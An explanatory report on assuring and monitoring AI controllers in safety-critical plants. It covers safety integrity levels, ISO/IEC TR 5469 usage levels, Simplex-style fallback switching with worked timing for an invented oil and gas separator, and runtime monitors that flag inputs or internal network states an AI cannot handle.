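# Monitoring AI in safety systems and keeping operators able to intervene

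## What the AI, the safety system and the operator each do

Process plants, vehicles, aircraft, hospitals and power stations all contain equipment that can injure people when it goes out of control. Automatic controllers do most of the minute-by-minute work of keeping this equipment within its limits. A separate safety system stops the equipment if control fails, and a human operator supervises both. Artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means a model that has learned its behaviour from data, is now starting to control equipment, warn of danger and advise operators. Monitoring the AI means checking it and the equipment around it during operation. This is useful only if the operator or an automatic device still has the time and means to intervene.

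Functional safety is the engineering discipline behind the protective part, and most of its vocabulary predates the current interest in AI. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024) defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. In a safe state, that hazard cannot cause harm.

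What counts as safe therefore depends on the equipment. Closing the inlet is often enough for a pressure vessel, but a drilling rig that holds its position with thrusters drifts if everything shuts down. A second, independent control function usually has to take over in that case, according to *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a study by the risk-management company DNV for Havtil, the Norwegian offshore regulator.

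### A high-pressure trip and its arithmetic

Some vessels can burst if the pressure inside gets too high. An ordinary controller keeps the pressure in its normal range. A separate high-pressure trip consists of a pressure sensor, a logic unit that compares the reading with a fixed limit, and a valve that closes when the reading passes the limit. HSE, the British safety regulator, wants a trip to stay tripped until somebody resets it, unless the designer can justify an automatic reset. The trip is one layer of protection, a measure that can stop a failure from leading to harm. Hawkins' *An Introduction to Functional Safety*, from an engineering consultancy, counts relief valves, bunds (walls that hold back a spill) and manual action as further layers.

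A trip may wait for years before the plant needs it. HSE speaks of low-demand operation when the need arises no more than once a year, and engineers then rate the trip by its probability of failure on demand, where 0.01 means one failure in a hundred demands. Safety integrity levels (SILs) are bands of this probability. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives them as follows:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the risk falls |
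|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose the controller loses control of the pressure once in ten years. That is close to the lowest failure rate HSE accepts for a control system not built to safety standards, which is 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, or about one in eleven years. If the trip fails 1 time in 100, the pressure gets past it about once in a thousand years. Adding a relief valve with the same failure rate reduces this to once in 100,000 years, but only if the trip and valve fail independently of each other. If the controller and trip share a pressure sensor, one failed sensor can both cause the pressure to run away and disable the trip. HSE therefore asks designers to keep protective systems sufficiently independent of the control system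 and to account for anything they still share, including power supplies, cable routes and maintenance staff.

The 0.01 probability of failure on demand also depends on regular testing. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* separates safe failures, which may shut the plant down unnecessarily, from dangerous ones, which may stop the trip from working when the pressure rises. Some dangerous failures stay hidden until a test or a real demand, so the probability that one is present grows with the time since the last test. If hidden failures arise at a constant low rate λ per year and technicians test the trip every T years, the average probability of failure on demand is about λT/2. With one hidden failure in fifty years and a yearly test, that is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01.

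The operator can also be a layer of protection, but a weak one. HSE typically assumes that a person in a well-designed system fails to take the right action in one demand out of ten. If the owner has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps reviewing them, HSE allows one in a hundred at best, which is the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

### Why a learned model is harder to assure

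Hardware wears out at random, whereas software fails because of its design and fails again whenever the same conditions return. Programmers address these systematic failures by writing a specification and checking the program against it. This method is difficult to apply to a learned model from the start, because developers supply examples instead of writing rules. If the training data leaves out an important case, as ISO/IEC warns, the model is wrong for that case, and the error can't be traced to a line of code. Further training can make this worse by giving more weight to common situations at the expense of rare ones, which include most emergencies.

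A learned model can also be wrong while reporting high confidence. It will typically return an answer for any input in the right format, even one unlike all its training data. Any confidence score often comes from the same learned function as the answer and can be just as wrong. Markussen and colleagues point out that an operational scenario outside the AI's training may not set off an alarm. They add that some AI systems give different results for identical inputs, so a system that passes a test once may fail when the test is repeated.

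More testing helps, up to a point. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study for the British nuclear regulator ONR, gives two reasons not to rely on it. A system with complex inputs needs more tests than it is feasible to run. The output of a learned classifier can also change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, so the classifier can pass two test cases and still fail on an input between them.

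A short calculation gives the size of the problem. Let a model face N independent test demands, drawn from the same conditions as the plant will meet, and let it pass them all. If its true probability of failure on demand is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ᴺ. For the clean run to rule out p with 95% confidence, this chance has to be below 0.05, which takes about N = 3/p demands:

- 300 clean demands support a claim of 0.01.
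- 3,000 support 0.001, and 30,000 support 0.0001.
- For a controller that runs continuously, HSE's limit for the very best systems is 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. Three billion hours of clean operation is more than 300,000 years.

Retraining the model largely invalidates the count. The test demands must also resemble real ones, which is hardest to arrange for events that almost never happen.

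Markussen and colleagues see this as a problem that ordinary software already has. Nobody can test such software exhaustively, and no agreed method gives the probability that it contains an undetected serious weakness. They consider AI errors to be often a special case of software errors, and they recommend the established remedy of assuming that the control software will sometimes fail and putting independent barriers around it. Their argument is persuasive where such barriers exist, but it helps less where the AI is itself the barrier.

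### Four roles for an AI

ISO/IEC distinguishes three uses of AI: as part of a safety function, to control equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for developing safety functions. Offshore practice adds a fourth use, advising the operator, and broadens the third to include preparing safety documents in general.

An AI inside a safety function would, for instance, replace the trip's fixed limit and judge from many readings when to shut down. If it misses the dangerous case, the protection is lost. Bergh's 2025 presentation for Havtil, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*, gives a hypothetical example involving a kick, an inflow of gas or oil into a well that can end in a blowout. An AI is supposed to react to kicks, but its training data lacks the rare cases, and it does not recognise the combination of readings it receives. This role is the furthest from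 current use. ISO/IEC found in 2024 that mature functional-safety standards did not cover AI and that some explicitly forbade it. Markussen and colleagues expected no AI in the petroleum sector's safety functions in the near future. According to BSI, the British standards body, AI and functional-safety committees are jointly writing a new series of specifications, numbered TS 22440. The part with worked examples, which ISO/IEC also titles *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

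AI is closer to being used for control. At the end of 2024, Markussen and colleagues expected AI to be used in drilling, well control and lifting in "the longer term". Bergh's 2025 list of AI solutions "in use" or "planned" on the Norwegian shelf already includes automated drilling and crane operations, though it does not separate working systems from plans. AI control is attractive because the owner can rely mostly on a conventional trip to show that the system is safe. If the trip's own sensors capture everything that defines safe operation, the owner can argue that the trip will act whatever the AI does. But a controller that fails more often places more demands on the trip, as HSE points out for control systems in general. In the pressure example, an AI that loses control every year instead of every ten years makes the vessel ten times as dangerous, even though the trip is unchanged.

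An advisory AI does not control equipment directly. It may predict when a pump will fail, recommend a production setting or, in an example from Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, diagnose the state of a plant during a flood of alarms. Bergh's list includes both maintenance planning and production optimisation, and few established standards apply. Bad advice affects equipment through the people who act on it, sometimes indirectly. Markussen and colleagues mention that owners might cite an AI's data analysis as a reason to test equipment less often. In the formula above, testing every two years instead of every year doubles the trip's probability of failure on demand.

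DNV expected AI to be used first for preparing documents, such as operating procedures, test plans and program code. This role is also the easiest to overlook. Markussen and colleagues used a language model in their own study and had people review the final text. *Offshore energy industry urged to prioritise safety in the era of AI*, a 2025 trade-press article by Grant, describes individuals in many industries bringing AI tools into their daily work from the bottom up, which suggests that an owner may not know how much of this goes on. A wrong step in an emergency procedure can go unread for years. Monitoring during operation will not find it, so protection depends on careful human review, which Markussen and colleagues fear will weaken as trust in the tools grows.

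We cannot yet use accident records to rank these roles by danger. According to Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, an interview published in 2025, the regulator had received no reports of AI incidents. It had also set no criteria for reporting them, so the absence of reports is weak evidence of safety.

### An invented separator

In a hypothetical oil and gas separator, a mixture from the wells flows into a vessel, where gas leaves at the top and liquid drains through an outlet valve at the bottom. An AI reads the liquid level, the pressure and the inflow, and sets the outlet valve. If the vessel overfills, liquid enters the gas line and can wreck a compressor.

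A conventional high-level trip protects the vessel from overfilling. It has its own level sensor, its own logic and its own valve on the inlet. The AI cannot change the trip's limit or hold the trip's valve open. The operator sees the level and the AI's valve commands on a screen, and can take over the outlet valve by hand or close the inlet. If neither the trip nor the operator acts, the vessel overfills 20 minutes after a typical control failure, in which the outlet valve closes slowly, and 6 minutes after a fast one, in which the valve slams shut during high inflow.

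Monitorability is the extent to which people or devices can observe a system's inputs, behaviour and results well and early enough to detect a fault and act on it. The separator has three things to observe, and a different fault shows up in each.

- The AI's inputs. A level sensor sticks at 50%. The AI's commands look sensible for a level of 50%, so checking the commands reveals nothing. A check on the input can notice that the reading has stopped moving while the inflow changes.
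- The AI's results. All the sensors work, the level is rising, and the AI commands the outlet valve to close. A simple rule can catch the contradiction before much liquid has gathered.
- The state of the equipment. The AI correctly commands the valve to open, but the valve has jammed. Inputs and commands are both in order, and only the level itself, or the valve's measured position, gives the fault away.

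Watching the equipment covers the widest range of causes, but it is slower because the level has to rise before anyone can see the change. It also depends on separate instruments, because if the operator's screen and the AI take the level from the same sensor, a stuck sensor gives both a wrong reading. Markussen and colleagues require detection to be independent of the system containing the AI if a barrier is to work whatever the cause. They do not count a manual override as independent if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI.

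Monitorability therefore depends on the whole arrangement of AI, safety system and operator. The same AI is easier to monitor on a separator with an additional level sensor and 20 minutes for the operator to intervene than on one with a shared sensor and 6 minutes.

Many owners fill the gaps with a person. Havtil criticises companies for relying on someone always being there to monitor the AI and intervene, although research shows that people have only a limited ability to watch automation without losing track of the situation. Ringstad and colleagues, who work for the energy company Equinor, see the same over-reliance in published approaches to AI risk. "The operator will intervene" is shorthand for a chain of separate tasks, and any one of them can fail. On the separator the chain runs:

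1. Detect. An alarm sounds, or the operator notices that the level is wrong.
2. Understand. The operator works out whether the AI, the sensor or the valve is at fault, or at least that the level is truly rising.
3. Decide. The operator chooses between taking over the outlet valve and closing the inlet.
4. Act. The operator gives the command, and the valve has to move in time to stop the rise.
5. Recover. The operator brings the level back to normal, and somebody finds out what went wrong before the AI gets the valve back.

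Everything from detection until the level stops rising has to happen within the 20 minutes, or within the 6. Recovery can take longer, and rushing it is risky because if the AI resumes control with the fault still present, the same time limit applies again.

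## Deciding how much safety may depend on the AI

The owner of the invented separator can keep the high-level trip, or remove it and rely on the AI and whatever checks the AI. The AI does the same job either way, but the choice determines how often the checks may fail and how quickly they have to work. It therefore comes before anyone designs a monitor or alarm.

### Usage levels and technology classes

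ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, contains a classification for deciding how much safety may depend on the AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards published the full text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). One axis of the classification, the usage level, describes the AI's part in the system. The examples on the right are invented.

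| Usage level | Part the AI plays | Example on the separator |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | Decides when to close the inlet in an emergency |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system but cannot make its decisions | Looks for faults in the trip's level sensor |
| B1 | Helps only to develop a function that can decide automatically | Drafts the trip's program code |
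| B2 | Helps only to develop a function that cannot decide automatically | Drafts the code of a fault display |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Controls the outlet valve |
| D | Is outside the safety function, and segregation and control of its behaviour prevent any effect on it | Forecasts production on a separate computer |

The other axis describes the technology. Engineers can develop and review a Class I technology with existing functional-safety standards. For Class II, these standards are sufficient only when combined with additional methods. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. One product may contain several classes. For example, the ordinary software libraries under a neural network can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

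At levels A1 to C, a Class I technology has to meet the existing standards. A Class II technology also has to meet further requirements, such as those on testing, architecture and the development process. The classification gives no guidance for Class III, because nobody knew a sufficient set of methods when ISO and IEC published it. At Level D, the risk-reduction concepts of existing standards are enough for every class, and the model may keep learning in operation, which is not allowed at the other levels.

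Whether an AI belongs in level C or level D therefore matters a lot. The Bureau of Indian Standards text's example of level C is an AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The separator's AI does this, even if it shares nothing with the trip. To claim level D, the owner would have to limit the AI's behaviour enough that the trip is needed no more often than before.

People can easily disagree about which level applies to a design. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, describe an AI for hydrogen bunkering, the transfer of hydrogen fuel to a ship. The AI estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread. A conventional shutdown system acts by itself when the gas reaches the lowest concentration that can burn. They put the AI in level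 D because the shutdown works without it. But the forecast is meant to help operators act early and avoid a shutdown, which changes how often the shutdown is needed (the demand rate), and a falsely reassuring forecast could leave more leaks for the shutdown to deal with. The AI and the shutdown also use the same inputs. For these reasons, level C seems the more cautious classification.

### AI in front of an independent trip

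In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025), of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, start from the architecture. They argue that owners mostly want AI for better performance, and that requiring the AI itself to be safe restricts it and may not be necessary.

In their first case the plant already has a controller that seldom triggers the safety function. It also has a safety function that is adequately safe and adequately independent of the controller. The owner adds AI as follows:

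1. The existing controller and the safety function stay in place.
2. The AI goes in beside the existing controller.
3. A monitor reads the state of the equipment. In every control cycle it decides whether the AI or the existing controller sets the next command.
4. The owner shows that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety function.

When the AI makes a mistake, the monitor hands control back to the old controller. If the monitor misses the mistake, the safety function stops the equipment and the owner loses production. Winther and Fredriksen therefore treat AI faults in this case as mainly a reliability problem. The safety argument does not depend on how the AI works internally, so the AI can keep learning while it runs. However, the owner has to develop the monitor and document more independence than before.

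They say that safety will be as before. This holds only if the trip doesn't have to act more often, and it is the monitor that has to ensure this. Suppose the separator's old controller loses control of the level once in ten years and the trip fails 1 time in 100, so that the vessel overfills about once in 1,000 years. The new AI loses control once a year. If the monitor and the old controller together fail to catch 1 loss in 10, the trip still has to act once in ten years and the overfill rate is unchanged:

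1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

A probability of failure on demand of 0.1 is a modest target. By the 3/p rule, about 30 realistic test demands without a miss would support it. The calculation also assumes that the monitor and the trip fail independently.

### AI where the controller itself keeps the equipment safe

In the second case there is no separate safety function, and the controller alone keeps the equipment out of unsafe states. The owner again adds an AI and a monitor and keeps the old controller, which now serves as the fallback controller. According to Winther and Fredriksen, the owner has to substantiate three claims:

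1. The monitor detects that the equipment has left its defined bounds, and transfers control before the equipment enters an unsafe state.
2. The fallback controller can avoid the unsafe state once it has control.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the fallback controller to fail at this.

The old controller's good record supports the second claim less than it seems to. On the separator, that record comes from years of holding the level near 50%. As a fallback, the controller takes over only when the level is already high and rising, a situation it may hardly ever have handled. It also uses the same outlet valve as the AI. If that valve has jammed shut, neither controller can open it, so the fallback needs another way to stop the rise, such as reducing the inflow.

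The third claim concerns everything the parts share. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance (2017)* gives the example of an operating system fault that crashes the safety controller or the module that decides when to switch. The equipment is then unprotected, no matter how well engineers have verified the fallback's control law. An AI that keeps sending commands to the valve after the switch would also defeat the fallback.

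If there is no trip and the AI loses control every year, the monitor and fallback may fail in only 1 out of 1,000 losses of control to keep the overfill rate at once in 1,000 years. This requirement is a hundred times stricter than in the first case and lies on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Supporting it by testing alone would take about 3,000 test demands without a failure. Winther and Fredriksen prefer the first arrangement but consider the second viable in many situations. They say the key question is how fast the equipment can change state.

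### Whether the fallback can take over in time

Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. It has a high-performance controller (here the AI), a simpler controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. The broader term in aviation is runtime assurance. The standards organisation ASTM (2021) covers it in standard practice F3269, whose appendices describe a machine-learning autopilot and give an example of timing requirements. In ASTM's version, the safety monitor can watch the complex function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. If the monitor finds a problem, it disengages the complex function and starts a recovery function.

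The F-16 fighter has such a system for avoiding the ground, with the pilot in the AI's role. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 event in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, and he could not respond to cockpit warnings or his instructor's calls. The automatic system levelled the wings, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

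A monitor that waits until the equipment breaks a limit is usually too late. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no driver or controller can now prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the equipment inside a smaller region, from which the fallback can still avoid the unsafe state. The Simplex literature calls these the recoverable states. For the switch to work,

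detection time + switching time + recovery time < time from the monitored bound to the unsafe state.

The right-hand side has to assume the fastest credible failure. Detection time includes the wait for the next reading, since the equipment may cross the bound just after the last one. *SOTER (2018)*, a framework for robots, switches when the robot could leave the safe region in less than two sampling periods. This leaves time to act even if a full period passes before the next reading.

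On the separator, let the normal level be 50%, the trip limit 85% and overfilling 100%. In the fast failure, the level goes from 50% to 100% in 6 minutes, or about 8.3 percentage points a minute. The monitor's bound is 70%. The other numbers are also assumptions:

- Detection takes up to 30 seconds, because the monitor reads the level every 10 seconds and waits for three high readings in a row to avoid reacting to noise.
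- Switching takes 5 seconds.
- Recovery takes 45 seconds, the time the fallback needs to open the outlet valve far enough to stop the rise.

The total is 80 seconds. The level takes 108 seconds to rise from 70% to the trip limit, so the fallback succeeds with 28 seconds to spare, and the level peaks at about 81%. If a sticky valve stretches recovery to 90 seconds, the total is 125 seconds and the trip acts first, causing an unwanted shutdown but protecting the compressor. With no trip, the fallback has 216 seconds before the level goes from 70% to overfilling, but missing that deadline puts liquid in the gas line. Using a person as the fallback would add minutes to the total instead of seconds.

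A slow rise in the level does not make it safe to leave the AI in control for longer, because the AI could still shut the valve at any moment. In the 20-minute failure, the level rises by 2.5 points a minute on average, or about 3 points in 80 seconds, so a switch at 81% would be early enough if the level kept rising at that rate. If the AI suddenly shut the valve at 81%, however, the level would reach about 92%. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems (2020)* describes the usual precaution, a margin based on the maximum rate of change and the length of a time step. On the separator, applying the maximum rate to the full 80 seconds gives a margin of 11 points, so the bound for switching can be no higher than about 74% if the system is to avoid a trip.

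The hard part is often knowing which states are recoverable. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification (2026)* identifies this as the constraint on safe switching logic. The recoverable region is easy to calculate for a separator with one level and one valve, but not for an aircraft or a distillation column. An engineer who is unsure of the region has to make the fallback take over early and accept that it will often do so unnecessarily.

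The design also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If the AI gets the valve back as soon as the level falls to 69%, it may repeat the mistake, and control will switch back and forth between the AI and the fallback. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture (2025)* requires the system to be stable under the fallback first, and ensures this with a minimum average time between switches. On the separator, the AI might regain control once the level has stayed below 55% for ten minutes.

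### Watching the AI's commands or the equipment

A monitor can check the AI's result, in this case the valve command, or the state of the equipment. Suppose a rule rejects any command that fully closes the outlet during high inflow. In the fast failure, this rule acts within one control cycle, before the level has moved. The level monitor takes up to nearly three minutes, because the level needs 144 seconds to reach 70% and the monitor then needs up to 30 more to confirm the reading. However, the level monitor also catches faults outside the AI, such as a jammed valve.

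They also differ in how much they restrict the AI. An AI might have a good reason to close the outlet for half a minute, for example to hold liquid back while equipment downstream is overloaded. The command rule forbids this, while the level monitor allows it as long as the level stays below 70%. Winther and Fredriksen see this as the main advantage of monitoring the state, because the monitor intervenes at the last possible moment and so leaves the AI the most freedom. A check on results discards any answer that does not meet its criteria, even if the AI's answer was the better one. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that simple output limits can restrict an AI so much that it merely imitates the limiter, which removes the reason for having the AI. It also says that limits based only on the input are usually unsuitable for equipment that responds with a delay.

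A monitor can also combine the two by predicting the effect of a command. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, the decision module calculates where the AI's proposed action would take the system one control period later, and switches away from the AI if that state is outside the safe region. This avoids the wait and the blanket rule, but it needs an accurate model of the equipment. On the separator, it would make sense to use a command check so that the monitor responds quickly, and to base the safety argument on the level, measured with a sensor that the AI doesn't use.

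### Where safe use is not enough

Winther and Fredriksen's argument works well for the separator because a cheap instrument can measure the dangerous quantity, but it is much weaker when only another AI could recognise the danger.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) aim to trust the AI as little as possible and guard it with simpler, conventionally engineered parts. This works for an unmanned aircraft that is safe anywhere inside a fixed block of airspace, because conventional navigation can detect when the aircraft is about to leave and conventional guidance can turn it back. Their central difficulty is that a guard may depend on the AI's own perception. A self-driving car, for example, uses machine learning to locate pedestrians from cameras and other sensors. If the AI fails to detect a pedestrian, a guard that relies on the same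 picture of the road will approve a path that hits them.

Better sensors don't automatically solve this. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian after its radar and lidar (a laser scanner) had detected her for more than five seconds. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never determined where she was heading.

In an example they call simplified, Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could avoid collisions with radar or lidar and simple rules, and follow its lane using a cable in the road. Bloomfield and Rushby object that emergency braking deals with only some of the hazards. They cite an American study that sorted accidents into 37 categories, and tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic braking did nothing against sideways collisions at intersections. A car with more capable perception could react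 earlier and more gently, but that perception would itself use machine learning, and nobody can yet assure it to the level required. Bloomfield and Rushby's argument is stronger for vehicles on open roads. Of the seven architectures they compare, the three they consider assurable all include a conventionally engineered backup.

A second weakness is that a trip can itself be hazardous or very costly. A car that brakes hard for a cardboard box may be hit from behind, and San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency services. In such cases, calling false alarms "mainly a reliability problem" is too mild, because every false alarm from the AI creates some danger. Nuclear plants deal with this by adding an intermediate layer, a limitation system that keeps the reactor within a safe range while it continues to run. The shutdown system acts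 only if that fails. Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same approach for AI, with a second, differently built AI system focused on safety to reduce the number of crude interventions. Assurance then rests on the conventional backup.

The third weakness is that the AI and its monitor can fail together. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby reject this multiplication as simplistic, because nobody can feasibly test for that degree of independence and some situations are hard for every perception system. A diagram that shows the two systems as separate boxes is little evidence that they are independent. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale (2026)* lists shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory as things a safety case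 for a Simplex arrangement still has to examine. If the separator's AI and monitor share a level sensor and it sticks, the vessel has no protection left unless the owner has kept the trip.

Havtil's *AI on the fast track* predicts that the lack of independent detection will limit where the petroleum industry can safely introduce AI. It also says that higher automation is moving many industries into a grey area, where an operation stays safe only if complex functions work continuously. System architecture can't remove the need to trust these functions.

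### The case for assuring the model as well

When no simple guard or backup exists, some of the safety argument has to rest on the AI. TR 5469 lists three architectural remedies: a backup without AI, a supervisor that confines the AI to safe actions, and several AI models whose results a further component compares or combines. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a set of slides on a draft of TR 5469, presents the third as the option left when the first two are unavailable. Using different teams, training data and sensors makes the models less likely to share mistakes, but someone still has to show that the individual models are good enough to be worth combining.

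*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, sets out ten "pillars of assurance" for AI in safety systems, including hazard analysis, data, verification, human factors and maintenance. It does not present them as a finished method. AI techniques differ so much from those in conventional safety standards that the IET sees a gap, which owners will have to fill with alternative safety arguments.

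Even a well-guarded AI needs some of this work. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller but cannot fully replace it. For example, if the separator's AI loses control every month instead of every year, the monitor and fallback have to catch about 119 out of 120 losses, rather than 9 out of 10, so that the trip is needed no more often than before.

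The same effort gives more confidence when it goes into a conventional guard. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical method for systems with a design that engineers thoroughly understand. If the design evidence already makes them 95% confident that the system contains no faults, a period of testing without a failure makes it likely that the system will run for another ten times as long without one. So 10,000 hours of tests can support 100,000 hours of operation. Nobody has that initial confidence in a neural network.

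The separator's owner should therefore spend money first on the trip and the independent level sensor, then on the model's training data. The owner of a crane that relies on cameras to avoid people may not have this option. If no simple sensor can tell a person from a pallet, and stopping with a load in the air is dangerous, the vision model becomes part of the safety function. This is level A1 in the ISO/IEC scheme, and a Class III model has no accepted route to approval at that level.

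## Detecting inputs and situations the AI cannot handle

The separator's monitor can rely on a level sensor because the level shows the danger directly. An aircraft that finds the runway with a camera, or a crane that uses cameras to avoid people, has no sensor like this. Its monitor has to estimate whether the AI is likely to be wrong from the image, the conditions and the AI's internal signals, without a correct answer to compare against. A monitor of this kind could also help on the separator by rejecting a bad input before the level changes.

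### Three kinds of monitor and their order

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides these monitors into three kinds and applies them one after another. The table lists them in that order, with invented examples.

| Monitor | What it compares | Reason to reject on the separator |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-domain | Measured conditions with stated limits | The inflow exceeds the highest rate the AI was designed for |
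| Out-of-distribution | The input with the training data | Inflow and pressure are each within limits, but the training data never combined them in this way |
| Model-scope | The AI's internal signals or result with those from correct results | The values inside the network are far from those behind its correct commands |

The first two checks don't need the AI's output, so they can stop an input before the AI processes it. Much of the literature also uses "out-of-distribution" for monitors that read the network's internal signals. Dario and colleagues classify these as model-scope monitors, because an unusual internal signal can come from an unusual input or from the model's own mistake.

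Some errors get past all three. If foam in the separator makes the level sensor read 55% when the liquid is at 75%, the reading is within limits, resembles thousands of training examples and passes through the network normally. A second level sensor of a different type could reveal the error.

### Rules on measured conditions

An operating-domain monitor applies explicit rules, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe one from the German Aerospace Center. Their AI looks for people on an air-taxi landing site, and a drone stands in for the taxi. The monitor works as follows:

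1. Read position, speed and attitude from the flight sensors.
2. Calculate the height above ground by subtracting the terrain height on a map from the satellite altitude.
3. Check that the height is 20 to 50 metres, the speed at most 10 metres per second, the camera within 10° of vertical and the drone inside a virtual fence.
4. If any check fails, mark the AI's result as untrustworthy.

The limits come from the training images and engineering judgement. People look smaller from higher up, for example, and speed blurs the image.

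The team flew twelve flights, all but the first over mannequins, and labelled 587 of the images by hand. Across all flights, the AI's precision (the share of its detections that were real) was 0.74 and its recall (the share of mannequins it found) was 0.51. Inside the operating domain, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87, so the AI still missed 13% of the mannequins. The improvement is large, but the team deliberately broke a limit of the domain on half the flights, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45°. A drone that rarely leaves its domain would gain less from the monitor.

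A rule also depends on the data available to check it. The operating domain of Dario and colleagues' runway detector requires clear daylight, but their data contained no weather information, so their monitor checks only the aircraft's position and attitude.

### Comparing an input with the training data

An out-of-distribution monitor learns its limits from data. Torens and colleagues reduce each image to four properties on a scale from 0 to 1:

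- Brightness is the average grey value divided by 255.
- Saturation is the average strength of colour, also divided by 255.
- Entropy measures how varied the grey values are. It is H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, divided by its maximum of 8. An image of a single grey has entropy 0.
- Edge amount is the share of pixels where a filter finds a sharp change in brightness.

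The monitor then needs four steps:

1. Calculate the properties of every training image.
2. Fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to each property.
3. Set quantile limits, which cut off the ends of the curve where training images are rare, for instance the outer 1%.
4. In operation, calculate the same properties for each new image and reject it if any of them is outside its limits.

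To imitate a faulty lens, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the camera for one flight. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, so the monitor would have had little chance of detecting the blur without the edge amount. That never exceeded 0.01, while images from the flights inside the operating domain had at least 0.1, so it could separate the two groups by itself.

Separate limits on each property can also miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. To detect these combinations, Torens and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, d = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)), where x is the list of the new image's properties, μ is the list of training averages, and S is a matrix that describes how the properties vary together. An image can have a large d even if each property is within its own limits.

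### Checking the network's internal values

A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons, each of which outputs a number. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, introduce box abstraction, a model-scope monitor that stores the usual range of these numbers for each class the network can predict:

1. Run the trained network on the training data and keep the inputs it classifies correctly.
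2. For each class, record the outputs of a layer near the end of the network.
3. Group similar records into clusters.
4. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest output of every neuron. With two neurons these ranges form a rectangle, and with more they form a box in more dimensions.
5. In operation, look up the boxes for the class the network has just predicted. Accept the result if the new outputs all lie inside one of these boxes, and reject it otherwise.

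In an example with two neurons, the training inputs of one class produce outputs from 0 to 0.04 in the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 in the second. If the network assigns a new input to this class and the neurons output 0.03 and 0.35, the monitor accepts the input. If they output 0.20 and 0.35, the monitor rejects it because 0.20 is outside the first neuron's range.

The check is fast, and it never rejects an input that was used to build the boxes. But a box can include regions where no training input fell, and the monitor accepts errors that land there. Clustering reduces this problem by replacing one large box with several tighter ones. Enlarging the boxes reduces false alarms but increases missed errors. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes another way to relax the check, by tolerating a fixed number of neurons outside their ranges.

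Other model-scope monitors use the AI's confidence score or an estimate of its uncertainty, for example from conformal prediction. Others look for inconsistencies between successive results, such as a runway that suddenly jumps across the image.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong results

An AI can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one. Dario and colleagues' tests on artificially degraded images show both. In the heaviest fog, their out-of-distribution monitor rejected about 95% of the images, although the AI was right on 71% of them. With a medium frosted blur, the AI was wrong on 39% of the images, and the monitor caught fewer than a sixth of these errors.

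*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) concludes that monitoring safety directly is better than detecting unfamiliar inputs, because such inputs do not always lead to safety violations. Its method detects more violations, and detects them earlier, but with somewhat lower precision.

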